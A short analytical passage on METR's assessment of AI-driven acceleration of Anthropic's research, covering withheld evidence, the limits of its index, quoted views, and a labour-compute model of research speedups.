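Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for dramatic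 acceleration.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck, but a twofold acceleration is too small to reveal one. In the labour-compute model with K = 1, reaching a speed of 1.9 takes 3.6 times today's labour if r is 0, 4.0 times if r is −0.2 and 4.5 times if r is −0.4. Nobody can measure research labour precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With 1,000 times today's labour, they would differ clearly, with speeds of 32, 10 and 5 respectively.
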